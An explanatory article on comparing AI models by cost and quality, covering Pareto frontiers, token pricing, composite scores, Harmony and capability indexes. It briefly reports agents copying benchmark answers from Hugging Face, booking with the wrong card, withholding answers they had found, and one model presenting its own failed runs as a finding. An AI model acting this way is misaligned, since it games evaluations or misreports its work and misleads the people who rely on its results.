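# Comparing AI models on cost and quality: what single benchmark scores miss and how to report a Pareto frontier

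## Benchmark scores, running costs and Pareto frontiers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Most published comparisons of AI models give each model a single benchmark score, usually the share of tasks it solved. Two models can solve nearly the same share of tasks while one costs many times as much to run, and readers can't tell this from the scores alone. A comparison on cost and quality reports both numbers. Often no single model wins, because the highest-scoring model is also the most expensive. Analysts then present the result as a Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which is the set of models that no other model beats on both cost and quality.

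### From tasks to a score

HumanEval, an early benchmark for models that write code, has 164 programming problems. The model writes a program for each one, a script runs the program against a set of tests, and the problem counts as solved if every test passes. A model that solves 123 of the 164 scores 75%.

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers often run each task several times for this reason. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses a measure known as pass@1, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines as an average over attempts:

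pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here pᵢ is 1 if attempt i was correct and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of attempts, including repeats. The company runs 40 hard problems from the physics benchmark CritPt five times each, which makes 200 attempts. Fifty correct attempts would give a score of 25%.

Marking can be more complicated than pass or fail. In AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out office workflows across simulated business software, the score for a task is the percentage of its objectives that the model completed, or zero if the model broke something it had to leave alone. A consultant's report has no test suite, so in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, other language models check each submission against a list of criteria and also compare submissions in pairs. Artificial Analysis turns the outcomes into an Elo rating, the system that chess uses to rank players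 from their wins and losses. A score of 60% may therefore mean very different things on two benchmarks.

A composite score merges several such results into one number, as a rule by a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The s are the separate scores and the w are weights that add up to 1. In version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations in four categories worth 25% each (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Within coding, FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of the total and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%. Results on a different scale must be converted first. For AA-Briefcase, the company subtracts 500 from the Elo rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5 and contributes 7.5 of a possible 15 points.

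The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the category scores behind one such total. Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general, and the average matches its published total of 26.0 to within rounding. Another model could have the same total with the science and knowledge-work scores swapped. There would then be a capability tradeoff between the two, meaning that each is better at some things and worse at others.

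### Tokens, prices and reasoning effort

Providers mostly charge by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. The count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and tokenizers differ between models. Anthropic, for example, changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7. The same page of text can therefore cost different amounts on two models with the same price per token.

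The list price is the published price per million tokens. It has one rate for input, the text sent to the model, and a higher one for output, the text the model produces. A third and much lower rate often applies to cached input, meaning text that the provider has recently processed and kept. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* page gave GPT-6 Astra as $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output, and the small GPT-5.6 Luna as $0.20, $0.02 and $1.20. The cost of a request, in the formula on OpenAI's rate card, is the sum over the three kinds of token:

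cost = (n_input × r_input + n_cached × r_cached + n_output × r_output) / 1,000,000

where n is a number of tokens and r the matching rate.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, these reasoning tokens are billed as output even though the customer cannot see them, and a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands. For example, if GPT-6 Astra receives a 20,000-token document and produces 3,600 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 400-token answer, the input costs $0.20 and the 4,000 output tokens cost another $0.20. The visible answer accounts for only $0.02 of the $0.40 total. With the same token counts, GPT-5.6 Luna would cost less than $0.01.

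Reasoning effort is a provider's setting for how much computation the model uses before and while answering. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though few models offer all of them. If a higher level raised the hidden reasoning in this example from 3,600 tokens to 19,600, the request to GPT-6 Astra would cost $1.20 instead of $0.40 at the same list price. Anthropic notes in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the setting also governs how many files the model reads and how much it verifies. The setting does not cap spending. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation calls it a behavioural signal, and a Claude model at low effort will still think at some length about a hard enough problem.

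List price is therefore a poor guide to realised cost, the total amount spent on a run, including failed attempts. Much of the gap comes from inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model.

### Models and configurations

A language model by itself only generates text. To repair a program or fill in a web form, it needs a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code that lets it act as an agent, working in steps and reading the result of each. Scaffolds can matter as much as models. The researchers who run Princeton University's *HAL*, a public leaderboard for agents, moved Claude Opus 4.5 to a new scaffold on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the computations in scientific papers. The model did so much better that, after correcting some grading errors by hand, they declared the benchmark solved.

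The wording of a prompt can also affect scores. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, instructs agents not to guess. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, which withheld answers they had found because they were not sure of them. They also found that a model's name does not always identify a single version, because some providers replace the model behind a name without notice and resellers may serve versions compressed to different degrees.

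A test therefore measures a configuration, which consists of a model version and its scaffold, reasoning effort, budget and prompt. The budget is a cap on tokens, steps, time or money. Leaving any of these unstated can make a comparison misleading. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so an analyst who tests both without setting the effort changes both the model and the effort level. Specifying the level does not fully solve this, since Anthropic warns that a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5.

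Some public leaderboards already report results by configuration. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists "GPT-5.5 (xhigh)" rather than just "GPT-5.5", and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots one model as several connected points, one for each reasoning level. "Model" is still a convenient short word for a configuration when only the model varies.

### Dominance and the frontier

Let every configuration x in a tested set T have a cost c(x), where lower is better, and a quality q(x), where higher is better. Configuration a dominates configuration b if

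c(a) ≤ c(b) and q(a) ≥ q(b), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

Configuration a dominates configuration b if a is at least as good as b on both dimensions and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier of T is the set of configurations in T that no other configuration in T dominates.

Take four invented models, each run once on the same 100 tasks:

| Model | Cost of the run | Tasks solved | Position |
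|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 50% | on the frontier |
| B | $20 | 70% | on the frontier |
| C | $40 | 65% | dominated by B |
| D | $80 | 80% | on the frontier |

B costs half as much as C and solves five more tasks, so a buyer who cares only about cost and tasks solved has no reason to choose C. A costs the least and D solves the most tasks. In every pair other than B and C, including A and C, the cheaper model solves fewer tasks, so C is off the Pareto frontier only because of B.

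The definition does not determine which of A, B and D is best. Going from B to D solves ten more tasks for an extra $60, which may be worth it to a law firm but not to someone sorting holiday photographs.

If C's cost fell to $20, B would still dominate it, with equal cost and higher quality. At $15, C would join the frontier, and all four models would then be on it. The frontier also depends on which models the analyst tested and which dimensions count. Adding a model that solved 75% for $15 would remove B from the frontier. If C answered twice as fast as B, and the buyer cared about speed, B would no longer dominate C.

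Two common ways to draw the result are a staircase, which uses only the tested options, and a convex hull, which also allows random mixtures of them. For example, sending each task to B or D on the toss of a coin would cost $50 on average and solve 75% of the tasks, a combination that no single model in the table has.

### Evaluation for developers and for buyers

Whether a comparison should include cost depends on who will use it. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two uses of benchmarks that people had conflated. Model evaluation helps developers and researchers learn which change to a model's design or training data made it more accurate. Downstream evaluation helps buyers, such as a company building a product on someone else's model, choose which system to use.

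There are good reasons to leave dollars out when answering the developer's question. A scientific measurement should give the same result next year, but prices change. Kapoor and colleagues note in the leaderboard paper that OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release, so o3's accuracy per dollar rose fivefold without any change in the model. Large companies can also charge less because of their scale, regardless of how good their training methods are. Researchers therefore tend to compare models by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) or by the computation used in training.

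Developers still need to account for cost, because an agent can gain accuracy simply by trying again. On HumanEval, the 2024 paper's plain retry strategies matched far more elaborate agents. Developers who don't control for spending may therefore credit a clever design with gains that came from extra attempts. They need to hold some measure of computation constant, while buyers need the dollar cost, updated for every later price cut, because that is what they will pay.

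Measures used in place of dollar cost can mislead buyers. To promote its Mixtral 8x22B model, Mistral published a chart that compared models by active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process any one token. On that chart, Mistral's smaller Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B. But Kapoor and colleagues found that in June 2024 one hosting company charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B.

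A benchmark's design can also distort its cost figures, even when its accuracy figures are sound. NovelQA tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels, and it puts all the questions about a book in one request. Readers ask one question at a time, so a model given the entire novel must process it again for each question. The alternative is retrieval, in which a search step finds the relevant passages and gives the model only those. Kapoor and colleagues found the two approaches about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when questions were asked one at a time. The difference hardly matters to a researcher studying how models handle long texts, but a developer relying on NovelQA's procedure to plan a service for readers would have underestimated retrieval's cost advantage about tenfold.

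Dollar costs go out of date and vary between providers. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and propose publishing the number of input and output tokens alongside the cost, so that anyone can recalculate it at current prices. This takes little effort and handles price changes well, but it cannot correct for a workload that differs from the buyer's own, as in the NovelQA case, where the token counts themselves would have been wrong.

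Between 2024 and 2026, agent evaluations began to include cost. The 2024 paper argued for this when papers announcing new agents seldom gave running costs as a main result. In 2025 largely the same group built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. They drew a frontier for each benchmark, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, which publishes commercial rankings, began to report cost, time and tokens per task for every model in its index. By then the leading models were hard to tell apart on scores alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a shrinking gap at the top and a shift of competition toward cost, reliability and practical usefulness. The HAL team at Princeton University has since stopped adding new models to the leaderboard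 and turned to measuring how reliable agents are.

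## What an average over tasks hides, and when one number is enough

A benchmark score is an average, and very different results can have the same average. This affects the frontier as well as rankings. In the earlier example of four invented models, B dominates C, the only model not on the frontier. But C may solve all 30 tasks that B fails, and a buyer whose work resembles those tasks would need C.

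### How an average loses information

In an average, a model's strengths can offset its weaknesses. Suppose half the questions in a biology test are about microbes and half are about plants. One model gets 90% of the microbe questions and 50% of the plant questions right, while another gets 70% of each. Both score 70% overall, although the first doesn't score 70% on either topic. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) uses the same pair of percentages to illustrate the problem.

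A large subdomain, meaning a group of tasks on one topic or skill, can also swamp the small ones. In this invented test, 80 of the 100 questions are about biology:

| Model | Biology (80) | Physics (10) | Geography (10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72 right | 4 right | 4 right | 80% |
| Y | 60 right | 8 right | 8 right | 76% |

X wins by four points, even though Y gets twice as many physics and geography questions right. If each subject counted equally, Y would win 78% to 57%.

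Models with equal scores may also solve different tasks. If one model solves tasks 1 to 7 of a ten-task test and another solves tasks 4 to 10, both score 70%, but they both solve only four of the tasks. Someone who can run both models and tell which answer is right can get all ten tasks done. The models would also both score 70% if they solved the same seven tasks, so only task-by-task results can show the difference.

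### Harmony

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose publishing a second number, called Harmony, next to each accuracy score. It measures how evenly a model performs across the subdomains of a benchmark. To find the subdomains, an algorithm sorts the questions into between 2 and 20 groups. It treats two questions as similar if the model spreads its probabilities over possible words in a similar way, so the groups come from the model's behaviour and not from topic labels. The researchers then compare the model's accuracy on each group, aᵢ, with its overall accuracy, μ:

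Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

K is 1 for a group whose accuracy equals the average, and it falls toward 0 as the gap grows. The bandwidth b determines how fast it falls. Multiplying each K by wᵢ, the group's share of the questions, and dividing by the total gives k shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

Harmony is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of evenness, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

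H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Four equal-sized groups of questions with the same accuracy give a Harmony of 1. If one group had 70% of the questions and the other three had 10% each, Harmony would fall to 0.68, even with the same accuracy in every group. With four equal-sized groups and accuracies of 80%, 80%, 80% and 40%, Harmony would be 0.79.

The researchers calculated Harmony for 36 models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. One of the uneven benchmarks was ARC-Easy, a school science test in which questions about biological concepts far outnumber those on physics, chemistry, geography and environmental science. A model strong in biology can therefore do well on ARC-Easy without being good at science in general. Harmony rose with model size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in the Qwen and Llama families, so larger models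 did not always perform more evenly.

To test whether uneven benchmarks distort scores, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions that closely resembled others. They cut between 5% and 50% of each benchmark, removing the most where Harmony was lowest. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony but shifted significantly on those with low Harmony, so the low-Harmony scores had depended partly on how many near-copies of a question the benchmark included.

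Harmony can also hide uneven performance. If a model scores 90% on one half of a test and 50% on the other, the formula gives a perfect 1, because both groups are 20 points from the average. The bandwidth also widens as the accuracies spread out, so three equally large groups at 50%, 70% and 90% get the same Harmony, 0.98, as three at 65%, 70% and 75%. A high value therefore does not show that a model is equally good at everything, though a low one is a good reason to look closer. The group accuracies are more informative and take only one more line in a table.

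### Irreplaceable, sufficient and redundant models

Harmony describes one model at a time, but the value of a model also depends on what the alternatives can do. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, studied this with TabArena, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data. It covers 27 models and 51 datasets. Each model has been through repeated rounds of training and testing on every dataset, so a statistical test can check whether one model's lead over another is more than chance. For each dataset, the researchers sort the models into four categories:

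- An irreplaceable model has the best performance, and no other model matches it.
- A sufficient model is statistically indistinguishable from the best, but so is at least one other.
- A fallible model does significantly worse than the median model.
- A redundant model is in between. It falls short of the best without being significantly worse than the median.

The best results on each dataset make up what they call the peak performance frontier. Unlike a Pareto frontier, it has no cost dimension.

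Nine of the 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset, and leaderboard rank was a poor guide to which nine. RealMLP ranked first when TabArena came out, mainly because it avoided bad results. It was never irreplaceable and reached the peak on only two of the 51 datasets. CatBoost did badly on many datasets and was seldom sufficient, yet it beat every other model on some. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 looked about equally good on the leaderboard, but each was irreplaceable on several datasets where the other was not.

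The researchers then added imaginary models to the leaderboard. One that came sixth on every dataset ranked first by Elo rating and by average rank. This is possible because real models' ranks vary so much between datasets. A model that came first on 30 datasets and twentieth on the other 21 would have an average rank of 8.8, well behind the imaginary model's 6. Another imaginary model came either first or last on each dataset. Even when it came first on more than half of them, it missed the top ten on four of TabArena's five main measures.

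The imaginary sixth-place model would suit a company that needs one default model for many kinds of data and cannot test alternatives each time. Tschalzev and colleagues agree that averages are good for finding such defaults. A company that cares about only one dataset would do better with whichever model is best on that dataset.

The counts depend on the number of test rounds and on which models are compared. Failing to find a significant difference does not prove that two models are equal, as the researchers acknowledge, and with fewer rounds more models would look interchangeable. If someone released a near-copy of an irreplaceable model, neither would be irreplaceable, although the original would be as good as before. The models in TabArena are not language models, so there is no reason to expect that exactly a third of language models would be irreplaceable too, but the arithmetic of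 average ranks is the same on any leaderboard.

### Equal scores and unequal harm

Some failures are much worse for a user than others, but pass-or-fail marking treats them all the same. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the logs of agent runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and they report that some agents paid with the wrong credit card in flight-booking tasks. Other agents withheld answers they had found, as in the AssistantBench case described earlier. An agent that declines to book a flight, leaving the customer to do it, gets the same zero as one that books it on the wrong card and leaves someone with a charge to dispute.

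Two agents that each complete 90 of 100 bookings would have the same score, even if one hands the remaining ten customers to a human and the other charges the wrong card for all ten. An airline would pay a considerable amount to avoid the second agent.

Some benchmarks do penalise damage. In AutomationBench-AA, the office-work benchmark described earlier, an agent that breaks something it had to leave alone gets zero for the task. An agent that completes none of its objectives also gets zero, so the score doesn't show which of them did harm. Subtracting points for damage would show it, but someone would have to decide how many good bookings make up for one bad one.

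Successes can be unequal too. The logs also showed agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the tasks. An answer obtained this way gets the same mark as real work, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on a task whose answer is not online. Kapoor and colleagues say that evaluations seldom detect or penalise shortcuts or harmful actions. Finding them requires reading the logs, whatever scoring formula is used.

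### The case for a single number

The models in the invented examples above have sharply different strengths, but a real language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, even when the subjects seem to have little in common. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks and found a positive correlation between every pair of benchmarks, with an average of 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Human intelligence tests show the same pattern, which Charles Spearman explained in 1904 with a general factor, a single underlying ability that affects every test. If one general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, averaging their scores loses little information.

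An average over many questions is also less noisy than a subscore, because random errors tend to cancel out. In a subdomain with ten questions, one lucky guess raises the score by ten percentage points, so anyone who picks a model by its best subscore may be picking it for luck.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, takes the idea of a general factor further. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes it, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It addresses a practical problem with averages, which is that few models have taken the same tests. Old models were never run on new benchmarks, and many developers skip old benchmarks because every new model gets nearly full marks. The researchers therefore put models and benchmarks on one scale, with a capability C for each model m, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark b:

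score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, for example, a model with capability 2.5 scores 73% and one with capability 3 scores 88%. A steep slope means the tasks are all about equally hard, so a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

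A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, because other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers fixed it by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The published index uses the same method with larger numbers.

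A single capability number per model reproduced the benchmark scores well. R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The researchers had used these same scores to fit the statistical model, which makes the fit look better than it would on new scores. In a more demanding check, the capability number predicted time horizons, which are outside the index, better than a typical single benchmark did. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

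Ho and colleagues treated capability as one number to see how far the simplest version would go, though they do not believe it is one. The largest prediction errors formed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into code and Google DeepMind into images.

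### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* later used principal component analysis to look for what the general factor leaves out. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounted to general capability. The second component was much smaller, barely larger than one would expect from random numbers, and the rest looked like noise.

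The second component had positive weights on benchmarks where agents use computers, such as OSWorld, or do office work, such as The Agent Company. It had negative weights on benchmarks of video understanding and visual reasoning, and on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The researcher first read it as being good at agent tasks and bad at vision, and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague said it instead showed how much a model resembled Claude. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

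A dominant general factor could have two explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claudiness component slightly favours the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

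If the deep explanation is right, a buyer can use an index as a good guide even to an unusual job, but if the contingent one is right, the index is a good guide only to jobs that developers have worked on. In that case, a firm that deciphers nineteenth-century parish registers may find that the top model is no better than the fifth. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that is not in their training data, which is hard to do because developers do not publish that data.

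### Two tests that disagree

Zhu tested whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools, measure anything that a general index does not. Four of the study's twelve benchmarks are economic, including GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, whose July 2026 leaderboard covered hundreds of model configurations, but only 96 of these had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and their thresholds before looking at the data, and reported the two hypotheses that failed.

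One test counted the factors that were larger than chance would produce. Twelve benchmarks give twelve units of variation to explain. The first factor accounted for 9.53 of them, or 79%. The second accounted for 0.91, well below the threshold of 1.57, which random data of the same size would reach only about one time in twenty. By this test there is one factor, and the economic benchmarks do not have one of their own.

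In the other test, Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors extracted from them. The average accounted for 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, which is a strong result for one number, and the three factors accounted for 81%. On scores scaled to have a variance of 1, the three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so by this test there is more than one factor.

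Both results can be right, because a second dimension may improve a forecast even if it is too small to distinguish from chance as a factor. To pass the structural test, it must account for more variation than chance would produce, which can be quite a lot with only 96 configurations. The predictive test requires only a consistent gain, however small. Zhu concludes that a leaderboard should publish a general index and also list the benchmarks separately.

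The predictive result is the less certain of the two. It held for methods that add up weighted factors but reversed for methods based on decision trees, although these predicted the economic scores less well overall. The extra factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the gains are little evidence of anything specific to economic work. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the predictors included the other three, and leaving out all four at once would have been a harder test.

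Zhu also found that the general factor follows release date, with an R² of 0.5, so much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from new models being better than old ones at nearly everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to establish the size of this drop, and the interval included zero. But if the drop is real, a general index is less informative for comparing models released at about the same time, which is the choice buyers usually face.

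### Near-ties at the top of the index

The leading models now have similar ECI scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 169 in late October 2026, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it about a week later.

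Two models can tie on the index even when one is more likely to be the better model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a new way of calculating the index that gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. By this method, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, which it had tied with in October, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

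Even 99% certainty about which model is more capable overall does not settle which is better for a particular job. Epoch also calculates the index for separate fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses these to compare GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1. At the time, Astra led by 166 to 164 overall and had a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. A software company that relied on the overall index would have chosen the weaker model for its purpose. The field indexes do not always separate two models, however. In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were level again, at 171 each, though some scores in that field rest on only a few tests.

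The newer pair seems to differ in a similar way. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, chip design and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. The paper describes Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive, and a capability index leaves out cost.

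A near-tie also doesn't show whether either model is good enough, because the ECI can show that one model is more capable than another but has no threshold for being good enough to hire. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave the two leaders and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

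In an earlier round of this experiment, in October, six models each had one attempt at eleven tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning, with about the same background information as a new employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, both meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but their failures differed. Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. A manager would much rather have the cluttered chart, because anyone can see what is wrong with it, while the false finding might be published. With only one attempt per task,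 though, these examples do not show that Astra makes such mistakes more often than Fable 5.1.

The 65% average also leaves out a simple chart-making task, which the researchers dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. For someone who only needed such charts, Fable 5.1 was already good enough, whatever its average on the remaining tasks. Hong and colleagues also warn against overestimating the models. Meeting 65% of the criteria does not mean that 65% of the work is done, because the criteria that models meet may be the easy ones, and a person still has to find and fix the rest.

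### When one number is enough

One number is enough when the question is about the average itself, such as how fast AI is improving or how far one generation of models is ahead of the last. An index like the ECI is better for these questions than any single benchmark. An average is also the right guide for picking one default model for many different tasks, if those tasks are reasonably like the ones in the index and no kind of failure is much worse than another.

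A buyer choosing a model for a particular job should first compare the candidates' scores in each category. If one model is at least as good as another in every category and better in some, it will score higher overall under any set of positive weights, so the total is enough to rank them. If the lead changes from one category to another, as it did between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the buyer should go by the category closest to the job and use the total only to draw up a shortlist.

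Many jobs don't closely match any published category. An index is still a reasonable first estimate for them, since a plain average of other benchmarks predicted most of the variation in Zhu's held-out scores. But the buyer should also try the shortlisted models on a sample of the actual work. If mistakes in that work could cost money or hurt someone, the buyer also needs to read what each model did on the tasks it failed.

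## Combining tasks into a quality score and choosing the weights

The quality axis of a frontier usually shows a composite score that combines results from different tasks. Analysts use several rules to combine them, and these rules can rank the same models differently. A model stays on the frontier only if no cheaper model matches its quality, so the choice of rule also affects which models are on the frontier.

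### Weighted averages

Suppose that model A scores 90 in coding and 60 in writing, while model B scores 70 and 76. With equal weights, A leads by 75 to 73. If coding has a weight of w and writing has the rest, A's lead is

20w − 16(1 − w) = 36w − 16

This is positive only when w is above 16/36, or about 0.444. At a coding weight of 0.4, B leads by 73.6 to 72.

If A costs $20 to run and B costs $10, both are on the frontier as long as coding's weight is above 0.444. Below that, B is cheaper and better, so A drops off the frontier even though its scores and price haven't changed.

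Weighting tasks equally is still a choice of weights, since the arithmetic mean gives each of n tasks a weight of 1/n. An index with five coding tests and one writing test therefore gives coding five-sixths of the weight, whether or not its designers wanted that. Pooling all the questions instead, as in the earlier test with 80 biology questions, weights each subject by its number of questions. *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses at most 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each subset of its data to reduce such imbalances.

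The spread of a test's scores also affects how much it influences the ranking. If all models score between 95 and 97 on one test and between 20 and 80 on another, the second test will determine most of the ranking. When a test has its own units, the conversion formula sets the spread. For example, Artificial Analysis divides AA-Briefcase's Elo ratings by 2,000 before adding them to its index, so a lead of 100 rating points is worth 0.75 index points. Dividing by 1,000 would make the same lead worth 1.5 points, even though the test's official weight would still be 15%.

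### Standardised scores and exchange rates

Standardising puts all tasks on a common scale. Each score s becomes

z = (s − m) / d

where m is the average score of all models on that task and d is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The composite is the average of a model's z values. Subtracting m has no effect on the ranking, because it takes the same amount off every model. Dividing by d gives each task a hidden weight proportional to 1/d.

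If the spreads are 20 in coding and 5 in writing, dividing each score by its task's spread makes a point in writing count four times as much as a point in coding. A gets 90/20 + 60/5 = 16.5 and B gets 70/20 + 76/5 = 18.7, so B leads. The weights are nominally equal, but the ranking is the same as in an average of the raw scores with weights of 0.2 for coding and 0.8 for writing.

If writing scores are close together because the markers were reluctant to give very high or very low marks, standardising the scores corrects for that. But if the models really are about equally good at writing, standardising magnifies small differences, some of which may be due to chance.

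The spreads also depend on which other models are in the comparison. If adding a few models that write very poorly raised the writing spread from 5 to 17, while the coding spread stayed at 20, A would lead again.

Extreme values can also produce odd results. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) combined task performance with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the language model T5 scored 67, and a baseline that always gives the most common answer scored 32. But T5 used nearly twice as much memory as any other model, and its average standardised score was below the baseline's.

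The researchers' alternative, the Dynascore, converts every measure into points of performance at an exchange rate derived from the models themselves. They first turn each measure M around where necessary, so that more is better (memory used becomes memory saved). Then they sort the models by performance and, for each pair of neighbours, divide the difference in M by the difference in performance. The average of these ratios, ignoring signs, is the exchange rate r, and the score is

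Dynascore = w₁M₁/r₁ + w₂M₂/r₂ + …

If the average ratio is half a gigabyte of memory per point of performance, each gigabyte saved counts as two points. Performance gets half the weight by default, and the other measures share the rest equally. T5 scored 37.5 on this scale, and the baseline scored 22.8.

This kind of exchange rate describes what developers have given up to gain performance, which may be very different from what a user would give up. It also counts a tradeoff when one model beats its neighbour on both measures, even though there is none. Ma and colleagues call the rates a starting point and let users change the weights. Because every new model can change the rates, they advise anyone who quotes a Dynascore to state the dataset, the weights and the time.

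### Win rates and Borda counts

Ranks avoid the problem of units altogether. The mean win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models, over all tasks, that a model wins. The Borda count gives the best of m models on a task m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and so on down to zero. For a model with ranks r₁ to rₙ on n tasks,

Borda count = (m − r₁) + (m − r₂) + … + (m − rₙ)

mean win rate = Borda count / (n(m − 1))

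If there are no ties, a model's points on a task equal the number of models it beats there, so the two rules always produce the same ranking.

Both rules count a win by a tenth of a point as much as a win by thirty points. They also have a hidden weight that depends on the field. A task affects the gap between two models more if other models finish between them. For example, three models might finish in this order on five tasks:

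| Model | Tasks 1–3 | Tasks 4–5 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | last | 6 |
| B | second | first | 7 |
| C | last | second | 2 |

B comes first when C is included. Without C, A comes first because it wins three of the five tasks. C is worse than B on every task and nobody would choose it, but including it changes the result because it finishes between B and A on tasks 4 and 5, which widens B's lead there from one place to two.

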